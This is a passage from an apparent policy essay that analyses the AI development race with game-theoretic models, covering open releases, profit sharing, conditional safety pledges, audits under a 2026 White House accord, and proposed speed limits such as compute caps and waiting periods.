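There is some evidence that open releases speed up the leading developers. When DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025, Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". If customers can get the quality of slightly older models for free, a company can charge only for what its newest model does better, so it has to keep improving. We can't tell from a single remark how fast OpenAI would have moved without R1, but nothing suggests that R1 slowed it down.

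Companies also choose what to share. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, and two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private. It had written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Anthropic likewise removed evidence from METR's report. Keeping research private restores a lab's reason to hurry.

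Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, which are a further difficulty. If American labs published everything and a Chinese lab did not, the Chinese lab could combine their discoveries with its own and pull ahead. If American labs shared only with each other, they would have to keep the research from leaking, which becomes harder as more people have access to it.

Gan also counts only the danger that AI will escape its developers' control, but publication could increase the danger that people will misuse AI. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Detailed instructions for training a dangerous model would be just as hard to withdraw. Publishing everything might therefore slow the labs but give more people the means to do harm.

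Finally, companies might invest less if anyone could copy their discoveries. Scientists publish partly because being first brings them credit, but a company's investors want profits. In Gan's model, the prize stays the same size after publication, and computing power keeps growing regardless of what investors expect to earn. But competition between near-identical products would probably lower prices and shrink the prize. Lower investment would slow the race further, but it could also delay useful products and leave less money for safety research.

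### When the prize is power

The main objection to sharing the prize is that power and security, unlike money or a catch of fish, can't be divided. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided.

A partial reply is that sharing the profits still helps, even if nobody can share the power. Suppose winning brings profits worth 60 and power worth 40, while losing brings nothing. If the winner gives the loser half the profits, the winner has 70 and the loser 30, so the gap between them falls from 100 to 40.

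However, a powerful winner might not pay. Bova and colleagues note that a company with a windfall might become strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If the winner is only 50 percent likely to keep its promise, the loser can expect 15 and the winner 85, a gap of 70 that leaves most of the motive to hurry.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gets the whole breakthrough, and the follower accepts other technology instead because its own chance of winning was small. But the follower in this model keeps the benefits of that technology forever, even after the leader has won. A follower that expected a dominant leader to take those benefits away would have much less reason to accept.

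Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring, Euronews reports. A company that shares AI only through its own service can still shut people out. Giving people their own copies prevents this, which makes the sharing credible but also makes misuse harder to stop.

Profit sharing therefore looks most useful among companies in the same country, where courts can enforce a contract as long as no company has become powerful enough to ignore them. No court can force the United States or China to honor such a contract, so each would need to keep enough power to make the other pay.

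## Binding everyone or only oneself: pledges, audits and speed limits

In September 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Ted Green, who played ice hockey for the Boston Bruins. Most players in the National Hockey League continued to play without helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) begins *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with Green's team-mate Don Awrey, who had told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet. Awrey didn't wear one himself "because the other guys don't", but he said nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear them.

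Suppose a player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better, which gives him an edge worth 3 points over opponents in helmets, but his extra risk of injury is as bad for him as losing 2 points. If only one player takes off his helmet, he gains 1 point overall. Once everyone has done so, the edges cancel out and each player is 2 points worse off. A player who then promises to wear a helmet gains 2 points in safety but loses 3 to opponents without helmets. If the league makes everyone wear one, each player gains the 2 points and loses nothing to his opponents.

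By the time the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, about 70 percent of players already wore them. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, none would have done so without a rule. Players may have learned more about head injuries, or each player who put on a helmet may have made the next less embarrassed to wear one, as in a stag hunt. AI developers might also manage some restraint without a rule.

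### When one developer slows down alone

Gan uses a model of three racing labs to estimate how much one lab can achieve. In the model, racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. Gan holds one lab below that share and lets the other two respond. The last column follows from his formulas.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab slows | Catastrophe if all three adopt the limit | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
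|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the race) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

When one lab limits itself, it achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Its rivals also slow down a little, because with one competitor nearly out of the contest, each has a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize were smaller, rivals would react to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

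In this model, if only one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its expected payoff is about a fifth lower than in the race, because it almost never wins. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because the danger is lower and it has one fewer competitor. If all three labs adopted the limit, each would get more than three times as much as in the race. A lab that alone cuts its research to 10 percent, however, loses very little, because the extra safety nearly makes up for its smaller chance of winning.

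Anthropic has recently tried modest restraint. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

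Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's figures, a lab six weeks behind two level rivals would have a 31 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

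It is also unclear how much Anthropic is sacrificing by delaying. It is using the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, which it might have needed to do anyway. Amodei describes the steps as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. There is also no sign yet that rivals have followed. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited AI that improves itself for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

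Amodei hopes a careful leader will influence others to follow its example through what he calls a "Race to the Top", which includes the recruiting effect described earlier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence so that it can lead, and so encourages others to do both. He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

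### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can avoid being the only one to slow down by promising to do so only if its rivals do. In the two-developer game, suppose each can sign a contract to be careful, which takes effect only once both have signed. Signing can't leave either developer worse off, because if only one signs, both go fast and get 2 each, as they would have without the contract. If both sign, each gets 3.

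In a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to enforce the contract, but in a stag hunt a conditional promise can help even without enforcement.

Companies have written a less demanding kind of condition into their safety policies, one that lets them relax:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.
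- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 makes the company's adoption of its own measures potentially dependent on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

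The argument for these clauses is that a careful company loses business without making the world much safer if a careless rival is already selling something equally dangerous. The argument is reasonable when the two products cause the same harm, as when either would help a criminal make the same weapon. It is weaker when each company's system could escape control separately, because a second unsafe system then adds to the danger.

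The clauses also give a lot of influence to the least careful developer. If three companies each promise to match the lowest standard among their rivals, any one of them can lower the standard for all three. A single company can also prevent a pause if each has promised to pause only when the others do.

Companies can also misjudge their rivals. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 2 percent chance every month of wrongly concluding that a rival has relaxed its safeguards. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within a year is about 52 percent. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts and announce any change reduces this problem, because it would give rivals a chance to correct the mistake.

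In February 2026 Anthropic made its promises more conditional. It dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it will still do some things alone, but this time it considered the competition when choosing how long to wait.

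Competition law may discourage companies from turning such promises into a contract, because an agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel. Gan notes that American authorities judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks the law could treat agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

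### Commitments backed by penalties

The Anh Han, who co-wrote the race experiment described earlier, had already studied penalties with Pereira and other colleagues in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). The paper models a population of developers who race in pairs. A careful developer advances one step at a time and a fast one advances *s* steps. The first to finish wins the prize, but a fast winner loses everything with probability *p*. As before, strategies that earn more spread through the population.

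The examples below assume that fast developers move 1.5 times as quickly as careful ones and that the prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. Payoffs are per unit of time, and a careful developer would earn 1 if it won every race. A careful developer that races against a fast one gets nothing.

| Chance of disaster for a fast winner | Both careful | Both fast | Fast against a careful rival | Behaviour that spreads |
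|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Fast |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | Fast |
| 85% | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.23 | Careful |

In a population split evenly between careful and fast developers, the behaviour that earns more on average spreads. When the danger is 50 percent, careful developers average 0.25 and fast ones 0.56, so haste spreads even though everyone would do better if all were careful. When the danger is 85 percent, careful developers still average 0.25 but fast ones average only 0.17, so carefulness spreads.

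In general, universal care is better for developers when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, and care spreads without a rule when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. A rule that makes everyone careful helps between the two thresholds and is unnecessary above 78 percent. Below 33 percent it does harm, because it delays benefits that were worth the danger.

A regulator who punishes all haste without knowing how great the danger is could make things worse. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) propose an alternative in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to be careful, and either the other signatories or an institution punishes anyone who signs and then rushes. Developers who don't sign remain free to go fast. They find that this leads to good outcomes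 at every level of danger in a short race, whereas punishing all haste does harm when the danger is low.

The penalty is essential because, when the danger is 50 percent, a developer that breaks its promise to a careful partner raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.75. It will keep the promise only if the penalty exceeds 0.25.

These results assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, an assumption that fits ordinary products better than advanced AI. If a disaster also harmed other people, a rule would become worthwhile at a lower level of danger, and letting some developers stay outside the agreement would no longer be safe for everyone else.

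California's SB 53, passed in 2025, combines voluntary promises with penalties. The largest AI developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company that breaks its framework. But each company writes its own promises and can weaken them if it publishes the change with a justification. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of being first with a leading model.

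### What an audit can change

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of oversight:

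1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biology.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the White House added deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

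The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan argues that the accord can lower the risk but won't slow the race. An auditor may find faults that a company then corrects, or persuade it to spend more on safety. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, so each still gains as much from getting ahead. Turning its four layers into law would make them compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed. Even the fivefold increase in safety spending described earlier left the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model above 50 percent.

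That conclusion is right for an audit whose result has no consequences for the company. An audit could slow the race if a bad result delayed a release or drove away customers, because skipping precautions would then save less time or money. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so customers may never learn of a bad one. But it creates auditors who could later enforce a speed limit, which would be harder to introduce if nobody had access to the companies.

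### Proposals for a speed limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

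One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. This is useful by itself in a stag hunt, where each company will hold back only if it trusts the others to do the same.

In September, Amodei went further and proposed that outside evaluators work inside companies, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Parekh says that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, but that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, did not.

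In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

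The waiting period targets a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Suppose building a new model takes four months at today's speed of research, and each new model doubles that speed once researchers can use it. Until then, they use the best older model allowed.

| Wait before a new model can help with research | Time to build four models in a row | Time spent on the fourth |
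|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 14 days | 8.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 75 days | 10.5 months | 1.25 months |
| 9 months | 14.5 months | 2.5 months |

A wait therefore has little effect at first and more once AI is doing much of the research. It also makes a small lead less valuable, though every company still wants to finish first. When the leader finishes its fourth model, a rival one month behind has finished only two if there is no wait, but three if there is a wait of 75 days.

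The nine-month figure comes from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In August they proposed four measures and recommended starting with the simplest, though they would choose only one of the second and third:

1. A temporary pause in making frontier models more capable, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
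3. A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only some months after they finish training it, perhaps nine.
4. A limit on risk itself, for example that a company may not cause more than a 1 percent chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster per month, with outside experts assessing the risk.

The second measure would cap capabilities research at 5 percent of computing power. In Gan's model, applying this cap to all three labs lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, even if they spend no more on safety than before.

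The risk limit most directly changes what a company gains from speed. A company that finds a safer method may develop its AI faster, so competitors have a commercial reason to do safety research. But the limit is only as good as the risk estimates, which experts would make for systems that nobody has built. A limit of 1 percent a month is also less strict than it sounds. A company at the limit for a year would have an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and with three such companies the chance of at least one disaster would be about 30 percent.

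In December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that combines two of these ideas. From April 2027, it would cap the percentage of computing power that the largest developers could use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) hope that, very optimistically, the bill might gain about a year. They have advised one of its sponsors, so they aren't neutral, but they also list many weaknesses in the bill.

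Their main worry is that companies could move their research to exempt models, much as navies turned from battleships to cruisers. The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and algorithms have improved so quickly that a new model below that line may already be better than the larger, older models a company could use after a wait of several months. Becker could fix this by removing the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend. It would be harder to stop a start-up from using a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach that developer.

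Companies have so far done much less than their leaders have proposed.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay and its pause in general releases | Under way by its own choice |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A company rule that Anthropic can change |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Started |
| Outside auditors at all six companies | Promised by 31 December |
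| Published safety frameworks at the largest developers | Law in California |
| Limits on research computing power and a compulsory wait | A bill in California |
| A federal wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal |
| An international limit on speed | No agreement |

### Who gains from a common speed limit

Companies that ask for regulation may be trying to hold back competitors. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

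The suspicion is reasonable. If every company slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead, and Anthropic is one of them. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones. But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up could ignore them until it got close. The waiting period would also restrict the leader most, since it applies to a model much stronger than earlier ones, and followers could use the time to catch up. A company mainly interested in protecting its lead would probably have asked for different rules.

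Some details of the plan also go against the industry's interests. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, agrees with him on both points. Even if self-interest were the motive, that wouldn't show that the rules were bad, since hockey players who wanted compulsory helmets were also protecting themselves.

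China is a harder problem because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the example of four models, a 75-day wait causes a three-month delay, which is half of a six-month lead.

Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, mainly by restricting its access to chips. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This applies only to the part of Chinese progress that depends on American work, and nobody has measured how large that part is. The smaller it is, the closer an American speed limit comes to slowing only American companies.

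The Chinese government has its own reasons to distrust the idea. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and China has long objected to American export controls. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps those controls, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. To China, this looks like an offer to stay in second place permanently. A country that is behind also gains more from racing, as Roussel and colleagues found, so China might want something in return, such as access to technology. There has been some progress on smaller matters, and Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

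A delay may also fail to stop work that outsiders can't see. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security research, and some of what they learn could make later models more capable. A less scrupulous company could use unfinished versions of a model in its research and start the wait only when it declared training complete. SB 27 would partly address this by counting the wait from the last change to the model, so further training would restart it.

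Supporters of speed limits can reply that a limit can slow a company down even if some violations go undetected. Using a new model throughout a research programme involves many employees, any of whom might report it, and outside evaluators would make violations harder to hide. But a company deciding whether to cheat will consider how soon anyone would notice. Under SB 27, independent checks on how companies divide their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limit takes effect.
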